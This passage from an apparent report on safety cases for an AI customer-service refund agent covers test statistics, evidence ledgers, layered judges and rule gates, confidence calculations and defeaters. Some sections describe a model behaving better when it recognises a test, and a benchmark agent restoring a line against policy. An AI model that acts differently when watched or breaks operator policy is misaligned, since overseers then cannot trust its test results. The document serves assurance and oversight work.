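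Ordinary logs may not contain enough data for either method. If the rules block a request, the system doesn't need to run the judge, so the retailer never learns whether the judge would have caught it and can't work out what would happen if the rules failed. In tests, every layer should therefore return a verdict on every request, even after another layer has blocked it.

### What the retailer can write for premise 4

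The safety case should not include a claim that the layers are independent. Yang tested a rule layer and a judge on 560 actions and could not establish that they were independent, and most retailers will have less data. The claim that no single cause disables two layers is also too strong, because nobody can list every possible cause.

The retailer can make narrower claims. It can list what its layers share, such as the settings file, the model provider, the staff queue and the order database, and test what happens when each one fails or contains errors. The database is easy to overlook, but if it has the wrong delivery date, the rules and the judge may both approve a refund for a kettle that arrived two years ago.

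The retailer can also avoid relying on unsupported multiplication anywhere in the argument. The branch for premise 4 would then read:

- G5 (goal): Dependence between layers does not push any harm above its accepted level.
  - *supported by* St4 (strategy): Argument over shared causes, overlapping misses and customers who adapt
    - *supported by* G5.1 (goal, undeveloped): The list of things that two or more layers share is adequate.
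    - *supported by* G5.2 (goal): No failure of a listed item disables two layers while the agent keeps working.
      - *supported by* Sn4 (solution): Report of tests in which each shared item fails or contains errors
    - *supported by* G5.3 (goal): Every joint miss rate used under G4 is a measured upper limit, the smallest single miss rate or a bound for a possibly perfect layer.
      - *supported by* Sn5 (solution): Record of the joint miss calculations
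    - *supported by* G5.4 (goal, undeveloped): Customers who learn what the layers miss do not raise the joint miss rate above the figures used under G4.

The retailer can't treat G5.4 as an assumption, because the operating context includes some dishonest customers who will try to manipulate the agent. Until the retailer has tested the layers against people who are trying to beat them, it has to rely on limits that don't depend on recognising a lie, such as the maximum refund and the rule of one claim per account per day.

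## Evidence for the claims and the confidence it gives

Many goals in the retailer's argument are still undeveloped. So far, the only evidence the head of customer service can offer is 10,000 test conversations in which the agent leaked nothing. The strength of this evidence depends on the claim it is used to support.

A reliable record is enough to show what happened in the test conversations. The claim that the agent will rarely leak in use also needs statistics and a reason to think the tests resemble real use. The claim that it cannot email order details to a stranger needs a mechanism, such as an email tool that takes no address as input and always sends to the one on the account, and an argument that the agent has no other way to send email.

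### What 10,000 clean tests can show

Suppose every test has the same chance p of a failure, and the result of one test tells us nothing about the next. The chance of n tests without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the true rate is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance.

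That result is less reassuring given the volume of use. If the agent takes ten actions in a typical conversation, it takes 50,000 a month. If the 10,000 trials had been single actions, the result would still allow about 15 harmful actions a month. The true number could be zero, but the board can't conclude that from the tests.

The retailer tested whole conversations. It expects 5,000 conversations a month, so the bound is 1.5 disclosures a month, compared with its limit of 0.05. To support that limit directly, it would need about 300,000 conversations without a disclosure, or five years of traffic. A single disclosure would raise the number needed to about 470,000.

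The limit for refunds is much easier to test. If an auditor checks 299 randomly chosen refunds and finds that all were owed, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unowed refunds is 1 in 100. But the retailer expects 5.6 unowed refunds in every 1,000, so the auditor would probably find one or two and need a larger sample. With 11 unowed refunds among 2,000, the bound would be about 0.9%, which is within the limit.

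For disclosures, the retailer can test the dangerous requests separately. It expects ten buyers a month to ask where a redirected present went, and the layers can miss at most 1 in 200 of these requests if disclosures are to stay within the limit. About 600 tests without a miss would support that figure, instead of 300,000. But the smaller number depends on the estimate of ten requests a month. The tests also cover only one path to a disclosure, and missing 1 in 200 requests on that path would use up the whole limit.

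### Why agent tests mislead

All of this arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and representative, and tests of agents are often neither.

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, gives an example of the first problem. An agent never broke a certain rule in 456 recorded runs, which suggests an upper bound of 0.66% on the rate at which it breaks the rule. But the runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and an agent that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again. Counting each task as one trial gives a bound of 2.6%.

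The retailer's evidence would be weaker if its 10,000 conversations came from 200 scripts, each run 50 times with different names. If the agent always treated the same script in the same way, the retailer would have only 200 trials, and the bound would rise to about 74 disclosures a month. The agent does vary from run to run, so the repeats add some information, but the retailer can't tell how much without looking at how the results vary within and between scripts.

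Tests are also unrepresentative when the people who write them imagine customers who ask about one order and accept the answer. A real customer might paste in three complaints, attach a photograph of the wrong box and come back an hour later with a different story. Real order records also contain errors that a test database may not. Tests with deliberate attackers are valuable for supporting claims about attacks, but Huang would not count them as evidence about ordinary use without a separate argument that the results also apply there.

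A language model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would with a real customer. The clues can be as simple as consecutive order numbers, an account with no history or an unusually neat dilemma. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since training may have made the model especially careful in conversations that look like tests.

Suppose the retailer's model recognises 80% of the test conversations and never leaks in those. Only the other 2,000 are evidence about real use, and the bound becomes 15 in 10,000, five times as high as before. If the model recognises all of them, the tests provide no statistical evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The retailer doesn't know the true share and can't find it out by asking the model, because a model can react to a clue that it is being tested without mentioning it.

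The retailer can reduce the problem by replaying real messages with the personal details changed, or by letting the agent propose actions alongside staff without carrying them out. It can also test the gates directly by feeding them harmful actions. A rule that compares two addresses works the same way whether or not the customer is real, so the possibility that a model recognises a test hardly affects the evidence for the rules and permissions. It does affect the evidence for the model's training and, to some extent, for the judge, which is also a language model.

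### Huang's assurance ledger

Huang proposes keeping a ledger so that nobody mistakes one kind of evidence for another. Each entry lists a requirement, the exact system it applies to and the kind of evidence that would be enough to show the requirement is met. There are four types of claim.

| Type of claim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The requirement holds on every run, under stated assumptions. | The payment tool never pays more than the fixed maximum. |
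| On a named test suite | The tests exercised the requirement and found no violation. | The agent leaked nothing in the 10,000 test conversations. |
| Risk bound | For a stated pattern of use, the chance of a violation is below a stated figure, with stated confidence. | At most 1 refund in 100 is not owed, with 95% confidence. |
| Descriptive | A measurement that does not establish any of the above | The judge missed 20% of a batch of made-up requests. |

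A requirement has one of three statuses. It is "established" if the evidence meets the agreed standard. It is "addressed but not established" if the organisation has a suitable method but the evidence is missing, too weak or includes a violation. It is "unaddressed" if no method in use could determine whether the requirement is met.

Huang tried the ledger on 456 published runs of a telephone company's customer service agent from the τ²-bench benchmark. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and another language model played the customers. The benchmark's own scoring, which checks mainly whether the agent reached the required result, marked 231 runs as failures. Huang then added other methods one at a time.

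| Method | Runs it flagged | Runs flagged by at least one method so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 231 | 231 |
| Checker for 19 written rules | 338 | 391 |
| Check that actions had support in what the agent knew | 117 | 401 |
| Alarm trained to predict failures | 183 | 407 |

The rule checker found policy violations that the benchmark missed. In one run, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended and restored the phone line anyway, which the company's policy forbids. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the agent had correctly handed the customer over to a person. The rule checker found 30 runs like this, including this one, and the benchmark had passed 22 of them.

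In another run, the agent checked a customer's data allowance twice, told the customer that plenty was left, and then sold them more data for $2. The sale broke none of the written rules, because the agent had checked the usage and the price first. The support check caught it because the only reason to sell extra data would have been that the allowance had run out, and it hadn't.

#### The 49 unflagged runs

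The agent may have behaved improperly in the remaining 49 runs, which no method flagged, because each method detects only certain failures. For example, if somebody had misled the agent with a selection of true facts, every fact would pass inspection, and none of these methods is designed to detect omissions.

Huang left one formatting rule out of the totals because the agent broke it in 452 of the 456 runs, so the agent must have broken a written rule in at least 45 of the 49 unflagged runs. That rule, about mixing text and tool calls in one message, was trivial, but if a serious rule had been left out, runs in which the agent broke it could also have been counted as unflagged.

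Nor can a low failure rate on the benchmark stand in for a low rate of rule-breaking. If V is the event that the agent breaks a rule, F is a benchmark failure, and B is a run that breaks a rule but passes the benchmark, then

P(V) ≤ P(F) + P(B).

More benchmark runs improve the estimate of P(F) but give no information about P(B). To estimate P(B), someone has to check the runs that passed for violations.

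#### Two methods, one witness

The alarm and the benchmark both flagged 161 runs as failures, compared with about 93 expected if they had flagged runs independently. This overlap doesn't confirm the failures, because the alarm was trained on the benchmark's labels. Because of this training, the alarm also missed all 30 forbidden restorations, which the benchmark doesn't detect. When Huang trained it instead on labels for the rule against these restorations, it caught 22 of them, but 42 of its 64 alarms were for runs that hadn't broken the rule.

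Huang therefore counts sources of evidence that share labels as a single source. If the retailer trains an alarm on its judge's verdicts, it shouldn't tell the board that the two systems independently agree.

#### When a gate gives an exact guarantee

A gate that checked for an ended contract would have refused all 30 restorations. The rule checker had already found those runs, so the gate adds nothing to the total of 407, but it supports a stronger type of claim, that the agent can never restore a line after reading that the contract has ended.

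The guarantee holds only if every restoration passes through the gate, the gate keeps a record of what the agent read earlier, and the information it checks is still current when the action happens. Even then, the gate checks only the records, so if a contract has ended and nobody has updated its record, the gate will allow the restoration. A gate can also only forbid actions, so it can't make the agent run a diagnostic test after a repair.

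Adding the gate also creates a new system, in which the agent might respond to a refusal by trying something else. The old runs contain no evidence about that. Huang's ledger therefore records the ban as established for the system with the gate, subject to these conditions, and as violated in the system without it. It lists seven of the twenty rules as established only on the test suite, and the overall risk of breaking the policy as unaddressed.

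Huang used simple stand-ins for several of the methods, and the twenty rules are one reading of one company's policy, so the totals are weak evidence of how well such methods work in general. The accounting is the useful part for a deployer.

### A short ledger for the refund agent

The retailer's 10,000 conversations now have another problem. Since those tests, it has masked addresses, added a one-time code to the login and routed chat replies through a tool. By Huang's standard, the tests are evidence about a different system. The ledger for the repaired release might begin like this:

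| Requirement | Type of claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds the fixed maximum. | Exact | The payment tool enforces the maximum, and the agent has no other way to pay. | Established, if the map of its actions is complete |
| No order receives two refunds. | Exact | A rule checks the refund history, but nobody has tried two requests at the same moment. | Addressed, not established |
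| The agent leaks nothing in the 10,000 test conversations. | Test suite | Results from before the repairs | Addressed, not established |
| At most 1 refund in 100 is not owed. | Risk bound | No audit of real refunds yet | Addressed, not established |
| At most 1 conversation in 100,000 has a disclosure. | Risk bound | Planned tests of requests about redirected presents | Addressed, not established |
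| The agent pays for damage only if the item really arrived damaged. | Exact | No layer can inspect the item. | Unaddressed |
| Customers who learn what the layers miss do not raise the miss rate above the figures used. | Risk bound | No tests with people who adapt | Unaddressed |

The second row is easy to get wrong. If the rule runs for two conversations about the same kettle at the same time, both checks may find no earlier refund, and the retailer may pay twice. The guarantee is exact only if the retailer makes the check and the payment a single step.

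Risk bounds can be added without assuming independence, but the doubts about them add up too. If one path to a disclosure contributes at most 0.02 to the monthly risk and another at most 0.03, each with 95% confidence, the total is at most 0.05 with only 90% confidence. With ten paths, the retailer would need 99.5% confidence in each bound to have 95% confidence in the total bound.

### Arguments with more than one leg

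More tests reduce the statistical doubt but do nothing about the doubt that the tests resemble real use. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, put this into numbers. Suppose a system handles 4,603 demands without failing. If the tests are representative and independent, that gives 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. Now suppose the engineers are only 99% sure of those assumptions. If α is the statistical doubt and p is the chance that the assumptions are false, the total doubt is at most

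α(1 − p) + p.

The doubt has doubled from 1% to about 2%, and no amount of further testing will take it below 1%.

A second line of evidence, or "leg", with different assumptions can help. The safety case for the main shutdown software at Sizewell B had one leg about the quality of the design process and another about direct examination of the finished system. The retailer could also use two legs for the rule that allows only fixed replies about redirected orders. The first would be tests with realistic requests. The second would be a proof that every reply passes through the rule and that no fixed reply has room for an address.

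In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, α is 10% and each leg's assumptions have a 10% chance of being false. The testing leg alone gives 81% confidence, and a proof leg alone gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent.

That condition will often fail. Both of the retailer's legs rely on the courier's system marking every redirected order. If it misses some, both the tests and the proof will cover only marked orders. In the worst case, the assumptions are always false together, and the two legs give 90% confidence, no better than the proof alone. The legs are also linked because a single leak in testing would refute the proof's conclusion.

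Bloomfield and Littlewood also give a general reason to expect dependence. Discovering that one assumption is false suggests that the engineers don't understand the system well, which makes their other assumptions less believable. Even physicists were overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of measured constants such as the speed of light, despite having many separate groups to check one another.

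Littlewood and Wright later studied an idealised case in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities that can represent such dependence, though someone still has to supply the probabilities.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show how much combined confidence depends on whether the sources of evidence are independent. If testing gives 95% confidence and automated code analysis gives 90%, the two together give 99.5% if they are independent. They then multiply this by a 90% confidence that the two are diverse enough, which gives 89.5%. This is lower than the confidence from testing alone, which can't be right, because extra supporting evidence shouldn't make the claim less likely. Their more cautious rule, which takes the larger of the two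 figures when nobody can justify independence, gives a more sensible 95%.

### Passing confidence up to the top claim

If the retailer could put a probability on each low-level claim, it could try to calculate its confidence in G1. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using part of a safety case about an AI model helping criminals carry out cyberattacks. They followed Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and challenging such arguments.

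Barrett and colleagues examined the claim that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This rested on three smaller claims: that the developer could detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five and shut the model down within one more. Each smaller claim had evidence and a supporting condition, and a further condition linked the three, making seven components. Barrett and colleagues gave each component an illustrative probability between 60% and 90%.

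Multiplying the confidence in each of the seven components gave an overall confidence of about 17%. The more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero because the doubts came to more than 100%. By either method, an overall confidence of 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in each component. The seven components were only a small fragment of a case, and a case with 50 components would require about 99.9% for each to reach 95% by multiplication.

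#### A panel of language models

Some of these probabilities are forecasts about people, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. For such questions, forecasters sometimes use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points.

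On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. The researchers then asked it about eight possible flaws in the cyberattack case. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and repeated runs gave similar answers.

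Repeatable answers aren't necessarily accurate, though. Fifty copies of one model have the same training, so their answers are closer to one opinion than to fifty independent ones, even if the copies are given different job titles. The panel also gave almost the same probability to seven quite different problems, from undisclosed attacks to biased evaluators, which is suspicious. The panel may be useful for starting a discussion among human experts, as Barrett and colleagues also suggest, but it is weak support for a figure that has to reach 99.3%.

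Overall, they found that numerical confidence is hard to justify, but that trying to calculate it can improve a safety case by exposing its weak points.

#### Choosing how the claims combine

The figures are low partly because multiplying confidences gives a lower result when an argument is more thorough. Splitting a vague claim into five careful ones, for example, adds five doubts to the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby now accept that the two methods Barrett and colleagues used are of limited value, and no longer recommend them for general use. They replace them with rules for different relationships between claims. The table applies these rules to three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

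| Relationship between the claims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply conditional confidences (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| Each supports the whole claim, with overlapping evidence | Take the largest | 90% |
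| Each supports the whole claim, with independent doubts | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of rule can matter far more than the choice of inputs. The new approach changes little for Barrett and colleagues' three claims. Each step follows from the one before, so multiplication is the right rule. It gives about 22% confidence when the condition linking the claims is left out.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the averaging rule for arguments that take hazards separately, as the retailer's does, but it can overstate confidence in the whole argument. Suppose the retailer is 95% confident about refunds and 70% confident about disclosures. With equal weights the average is 82.5%, but G1 needs both claims to be true, and the probability of that can't be more than 70%. Graydon and Holloway made a similar objection to several older methods, in which many strong claims could hide a very weak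 one. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that assessors using Assurance 2.0 check the logic before calculating confidence, and would reject the very weak claim at that stage. This check would deal with a claim held at 5% confidence, but it might not catch the retailer's 70% claim about disclosures.

Herd and colleagues also make the author choose how claims combine. Their three scores for belief, disbelief and uncertainty are more informative than a single percentage, because "50%" could mean either that nobody has tested a claim or that the evidence is evenly divided. With three scores, an untested claim has all its weight on uncertainty, while evenly divided evidence splits the weight between belief and disbelief.

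They also score each link in the argument by how well the lower claim supports the higher one. In their example, every link has 0.05 uncertainty even when the claim below it is true. With perfect evidence at the bottom, belief in the top claim is still only 0.86. More realistic evidence gives 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

The scores can be calculated from counts. With r observations for a claim and s against it, belief is r/(r + s + 2). This gives too high a belief if weak evidence is counted as full support. A clean conversation supports the claim that leaks are uncommon, but it is very weak evidence that they are as rare as 1 in 100,000. If the retailer counted each of its 10,000 clean conversations in favour of "at most 1 disclosure in 100,000", its belief would be 10,000/10,002, or 99.98%. But an agent that leaked five times as often as the limit allows would still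 have about a 61% chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

Herd and colleagues list two open problems: how to handle dependent evidence and how to obtain all the scores. Bloomfield and Littlewood had the same two problems in 2004.

### Whether to give the board a single number

Engineers who write safety cases mostly don't use numerical methods to assess confidence. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people with an average of 16 years' experience of the work. All 19 relied on review by other people, 12 deliberately looked for reasons the argument might be wrong, and 9 used checklists. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system.

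Thirteen interviewees had a negative opinion of numerical methods and one had a positive opinion. Some doubted that experts could turn what they knew into reliable inputs. One didn't want to explain to a regulator where a figure of 86% had come from. Another objection was that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who don't know the method may trust it. One participant also thought the profession relied too much on review. The researchers recruited interviewees from their own contacts. At least 12 of the 13 critics had never used the methods on a real system, so the study is better evidence of what engineers do than of whether the methods work.

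There are still good arguments for using numbers. One is that words are vague. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, with serious consequences. Their opposite example is the Challenger space shuttle, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather. Another argument for numbers is that they can show which doubt most affects the result, and so where to focus further work.

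They also make people consider what happens if the argument is wrong. Suppose the retailer expects 0.02 disclosures a month if its argument is correct and two a month if it is wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the expected number is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 2, or about 0.12 a month. That is more than twice the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance of being wrong. The retailer would need about 98.5% confidence to stay within the limit.

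Nobody at the retailer can reliably distinguish 95% confidence from 98.5%. It would be more practical to limit the harm if the argument is wrong than to debate the percentage. If regular checks of replies about redirected presents would expose the fault within six weeks, and the retailer then stopped the agent from handling them, the average over six months would fall from two disclosures a month to 0.5. About 94% confidence would then be enough.

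The retailer should therefore give the board the ledger, with measured rates and their bounds where it has them, rather than a single confidence figure for G1. It can still try out different percentages, as long as it presents them as a way of finding weak points. If a conclusion changes when 95% becomes 90%, the board should know that the conclusion depends on a guess.

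## Defeaters: reasons the argument could be wrong

If the board asks the head of customer service to show that the refund agent is safe, that person will probably find a way to do so. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to explain away the rest, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. Safety cases seem prone to this bias because the author writes down the conclusion first and then collects reasons for it.

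### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. It exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod had a safety case, for which the manufacturer had charged several hundred thousand pounds. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss, and called this one "a lamentable job from start to finish". Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the inquiry's explanation that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork.

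*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that staff at the aircraft's base had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed. The manufacturer handed it over during a PowerPoint session when 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, were still open or badly controlled. Haddon-Cave thought people writing military safety cases generally argued that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and he recommended renaming the cases "risk cases". He also warned that GSN can encourage the same mistake, because the diagram starts from the goal its author wants to prove.

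The retailer's 10,000 clean test conversations could easily become its 30 years of flying.

### Leveson's criticism and the regulator's reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went much further than Haddon-Cave. She argued in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that an author can always make a case for safety, even for a dangerous system. People whose goal is to prove safety will concentrate on the evidence for it. Leveson proposed to stop basing certification on safety arguments.

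Leveson also overstated the Nimrod inquiry's findings by saying that it put primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave listed the safety case as one of seven factors, along with poor design, budget cuts and a long history of fuel leaks, and called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly.

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) stated that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates, but it gave no source. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson objected that the North Sea data did not support this. But he also conceded that there are few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to separate the effect of a safety case from that of other changes made at the same time.

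Wilkinson agreed with Leveson about confirmation bias, and so do Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who call it a credible criticism. Wilkinson's remedy is a strong regulator that challenges the case. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from the bias "in spades" if it is such a big problem. That was a good question in 2014, but the fatal Boeing 737 crashes a few years later make civil aircraft certification a less reassuring example.

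A retailer has no regulator for its refund agent, so it needs another way to make people look for flaws in its argument. The main method is to search for defeaters.

### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a recorded reason for doubting a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The term comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, particularly the work of John Pollock. In Pollock's best-known example, an object looks red, which is a reason to believe it is red. If somebody reliable says it is white, that is a reason to believe it isn't red. If it turns out that red lamps are shining on the object, its appearance is no longer a good reason to believe it is red, though the lamps are no reason to believe it isn't.

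Suppose the retailer claims that its judge misses at most 20% of unowed refunds, and its evidence is a test on made-up requests.

- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, an audit of real refunds finds that the judge approved 35 of 100 that were not owed.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, the people who wrote the requests had never tried to cheat a shop, and real fraudsters may be more convincing.
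- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself. For example, whoever labelled the test requests may have marked some fraudulent ones as honest.

The retailer needs to know which kind of defeater it has because each requires different work. If the audit is right, the retailer must improve the judge or change the claim. If the requests were too easy, it needs a better test, and the judge may be fine. If the labels were wrong, someone can correct them and recount.

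Authors use these terms differently. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) separates doubts about evidence from doubts about claims, as the list above does. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses "undercutting" whenever the evidence is inadequate, including when there are too few tests. A retailer that hires an outside reviewer should first agree with the reviewer on what the terms mean.

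### Eliminative argumentation

An ordinary safety case gets stronger as its author adds support. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, proposed basing confidence on the removal of doubts instead. The method that grew out of this is called eliminative argumentation, and the retailer could apply it to the claim that the agent never emails order details to a stranger:

1. *List the ways the claim could be false.* The agent might send an email to an address that a stranger supplies, or a stranger might have changed the address on the customer's account.
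2. *Find evidence that rules each one out.* A test shows that the email tool always uses the address on the account. Another shows that the retailer holds back order emails until the customer confirms a change of address from the old one.
3. *Doubt the evidence.* The tests may have covered an older release. The release numbers in the reports show that they didn't.
4. *Doubt the reasoning.* There may be other ways to email a stranger. For example, a customer's message to the courier might go out by email with the order attached.
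5. *Repeat* for any new evidence, until each branch ends in a doubt that the retailer has ruled out or has left open for everyone to see.

The retailer has now raised four doubts and ruled out three. Goodenough and colleagues write this as 3|4, which Diemert and colleagues say should be read as "three out of four", not a 75% probability. That mistake is easy to make because the measure is usually called "Baconian probability", after the philosopher Francis Bacon.

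The count is a useful record of progress but a poor measure of safety, because it gives every doubt the same weight. A retailer that has answered nine trivial doubts but ignored organised fraud scores 9|10, while one that has dealt with organised fraud but left five trivial doubts open scores 5|10, although its argument is probably better. The count also omits any doubt that nobody raised. A team that stops looking after answering three easy doubts scores 3|3, and its score falls to 3|4 if a colleague then finds a fourth. Authors can also inflate the count by rewording claims as answered doubts. For example, "the rules block second refunds" can become "the rules may not block second refunds".

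A deeper disagreement is whether answering a doubt should increase confidence at all. On one view, which Diemert and colleagues call deductive, answering a defeater only restores the confidence the argument had before anyone raised the doubt. On the other, finding and answering doubts raises confidence above that level. The second view seems right when the search for doubts was serious. If a fraud specialist spends two days trying to get a second refund for the same kettle and fails, the board has learned something about the rules. It learns almost nothing when the person who wrote the safety case raises a weak doubt and answers it in the next line.

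### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby keep the ordinary positive argument but also systematically challenge it. They want each step to be deductive where possible, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher claim must be too. They think doubts can go unnoticed in the usual inductive steps.

The retailer can try this on its own argument. Under G4, it supposes that each layer in turn stops nothing, and calculates whether the accepted levels still hold. It then concludes that the levels hold whenever any one layer is faulty. This follows only if a partly broken layer is never worse than one that stops nothing. Assurance 2.0 would require the retailer to state that condition as an extra claim, called a side claim, with its own evidence.

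The assumption that a broken judge is no worse than one that approves everything looks doubtful. If the judge breaks by sending every refund to staff, people who are used to a few requests will get 1,000 a month. Tired staff may then approve refunds that the rules had sent them because something looked wrong. If the judge had approved everything instead, staff would have had time to read those refunds properly.

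If the author can't yet make a step deductive, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim, unsupported by evidence, that amounts to "something missing here". This keeps the gap visible while work continues.

#### Testing evidence against the opposite claim

They also ask whether evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite, the counterclaim. One of the measures they discuss comes from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim. If e is the evidence and c the claim, the score is

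(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Strong evidence scores close to 1, useless evidence scores 0, and evidence against the claim has a negative score.

Suppose the claim is that the agent discloses personal details in 1 conversation in 100,000, the most the retailer accepts. An agent with that rate has a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a leak, compared with the 61% already calculated for an agent that leaks five times as often. A result with no leaks therefore scores only about 0.2 as evidence for the accepted rate over the higher one. It scores almost 1 as evidence for the accepted rate over a rate of 1 in 1,000. So the tests rule out an agent that leaks far too often, but they are weak evidence against one that leaks five times too often. Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise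 against putting numbers on such judgements and think "low", "medium" and "high" are usually enough.

At the largest scale, somebody can write a whole "countercase", an assurance case for the claim that the system is not safe. The retailer might give this job to its fraud specialist.

#### When belief is justified

The finished argument must meet the standard of "indefeasibility": its author has dealt with every identified doubt, and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts can remain as "residual doubts" if somebody has examined them and decided to accept them.

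If this standard is taken literally, no one could ever know that an argument met it, because a doubt that nobody has thought of might overturn the argument. The standard is more useful as a requirement on the search for doubts, because the retailer can show who looked, where they looked and what they found.

### Drawing a challenge in GSN

GSN has an extension for recording these disputes, called dialectic. A challenge can be a claim or a piece of counter-evidence, and a dotted arrow runs from it to the element it disputes. Any element in the diagram can be challenged, including goals, strategies, solutions and other challenges. If someone disputes a challenge successfully, the author puts a cross through that challenge.

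The retailer's masking of redirected addresses and its rule allowing only fixed replies both rely on the courier's system to mark redirected orders. In indented text, the dispute about this looks like the following:

- G5.2 (goal): No failure of a listed item disables two layers while the agent keeps working.
  - *supported by* Sn4 (solution): Report of tests in which each shared item fails or contains errors
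  - *challenged by* CG1 (goal, defeated): If the courier's system fails to mark an order, the masking and the fixed-reply rule both fail.
    - *challenged by* CG2 (goal): Both layers now act on any delivery address that the buyer did not enter, whether or not the courier has marked the order.
      - *supported by* Sn6 (solution): Report of tests with unmarked redirected orders

The cross means the author thinks the reply succeeds, but readers still have to judge it. In an example from Hawkins, a critic objects that a structured brainstorm is a poor way to identify threats. The reply is that industry standards recommend it, and the objection gets a cross. The critic might still point out that standards can recommend poor methods.

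Hawkins would keep defeated challenges in the safety case, because they show readers that someone looked for problems and explain why the argument has its present form. Diemert and colleagues interviewed practitioners, some of whom worried that readers unfamiliar with the method would see a page of objections and think worse of the system. The retailer could show the board a diagram without the defeated challenges and attach the full history.

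### Ten defeaters for the refund agent

Hawkins lists five ways to respond to a challenge: rebut it, change the system or the argument, add an argument for having confidence in the doubtful part, add one about how people will operate the system, or monitor for the problem while the system is in use. The table applies these responses to the retailer's single-failure argument. "Answered" assumes the retailer has made the change or run the test in the fourth column.

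| Defeater | Target | Type | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1. Approvers may take less care because they know the judge has already checked a refund. | J1, that a working layer only blocks actions | Undercutting | The calculations under G4 give approvers no credit. | Answered |
| D2. A broken judge may send every refund to staff and exhaust them. | C5, that a failed layer stops nothing | Undercutting | The system stops all refunds when 50 are waiting. | Answered |
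| D3. The courier's system may fail to mark a redirected order. | G5.2, no shared cause | Rebutting | Both layers act on any address that the buyer did not enter. | Answered |
| D4. Two claims for the same kettle may arrive at the same moment, and the rules may pass both. | G4.4, levels hold if the judge fails | Rebutting | The check and the payment become a single step. | Answered |
| D5. The access test took place before the retailer changed the login. | Sn3, the access test report | Undermining | Repeat the test on the current release. | Answered |
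| D6. The provider may supply the agent's model in place of the judge's. | G5.2, no shared cause | Rebutting | Check the model version on every call and refuse the action if it is wrong. | Answered |
| D7. A thief in a customer's mailbox may read a refund confirmation. | The assumption that customers control their email | Rebutting | Keep confirmations short. | Accepted |
| D8. A stranger who gets past the login can see what the customer bought. | G3.6, two layers against a stranger | Rebutting | None yet | Open |
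| D9. Real fraudsters may be more convincing than the made-up requests. | The step from the judge's test to G4.3, levels hold if the rules fail | Undercutting | Inspect returned goods. | Open |
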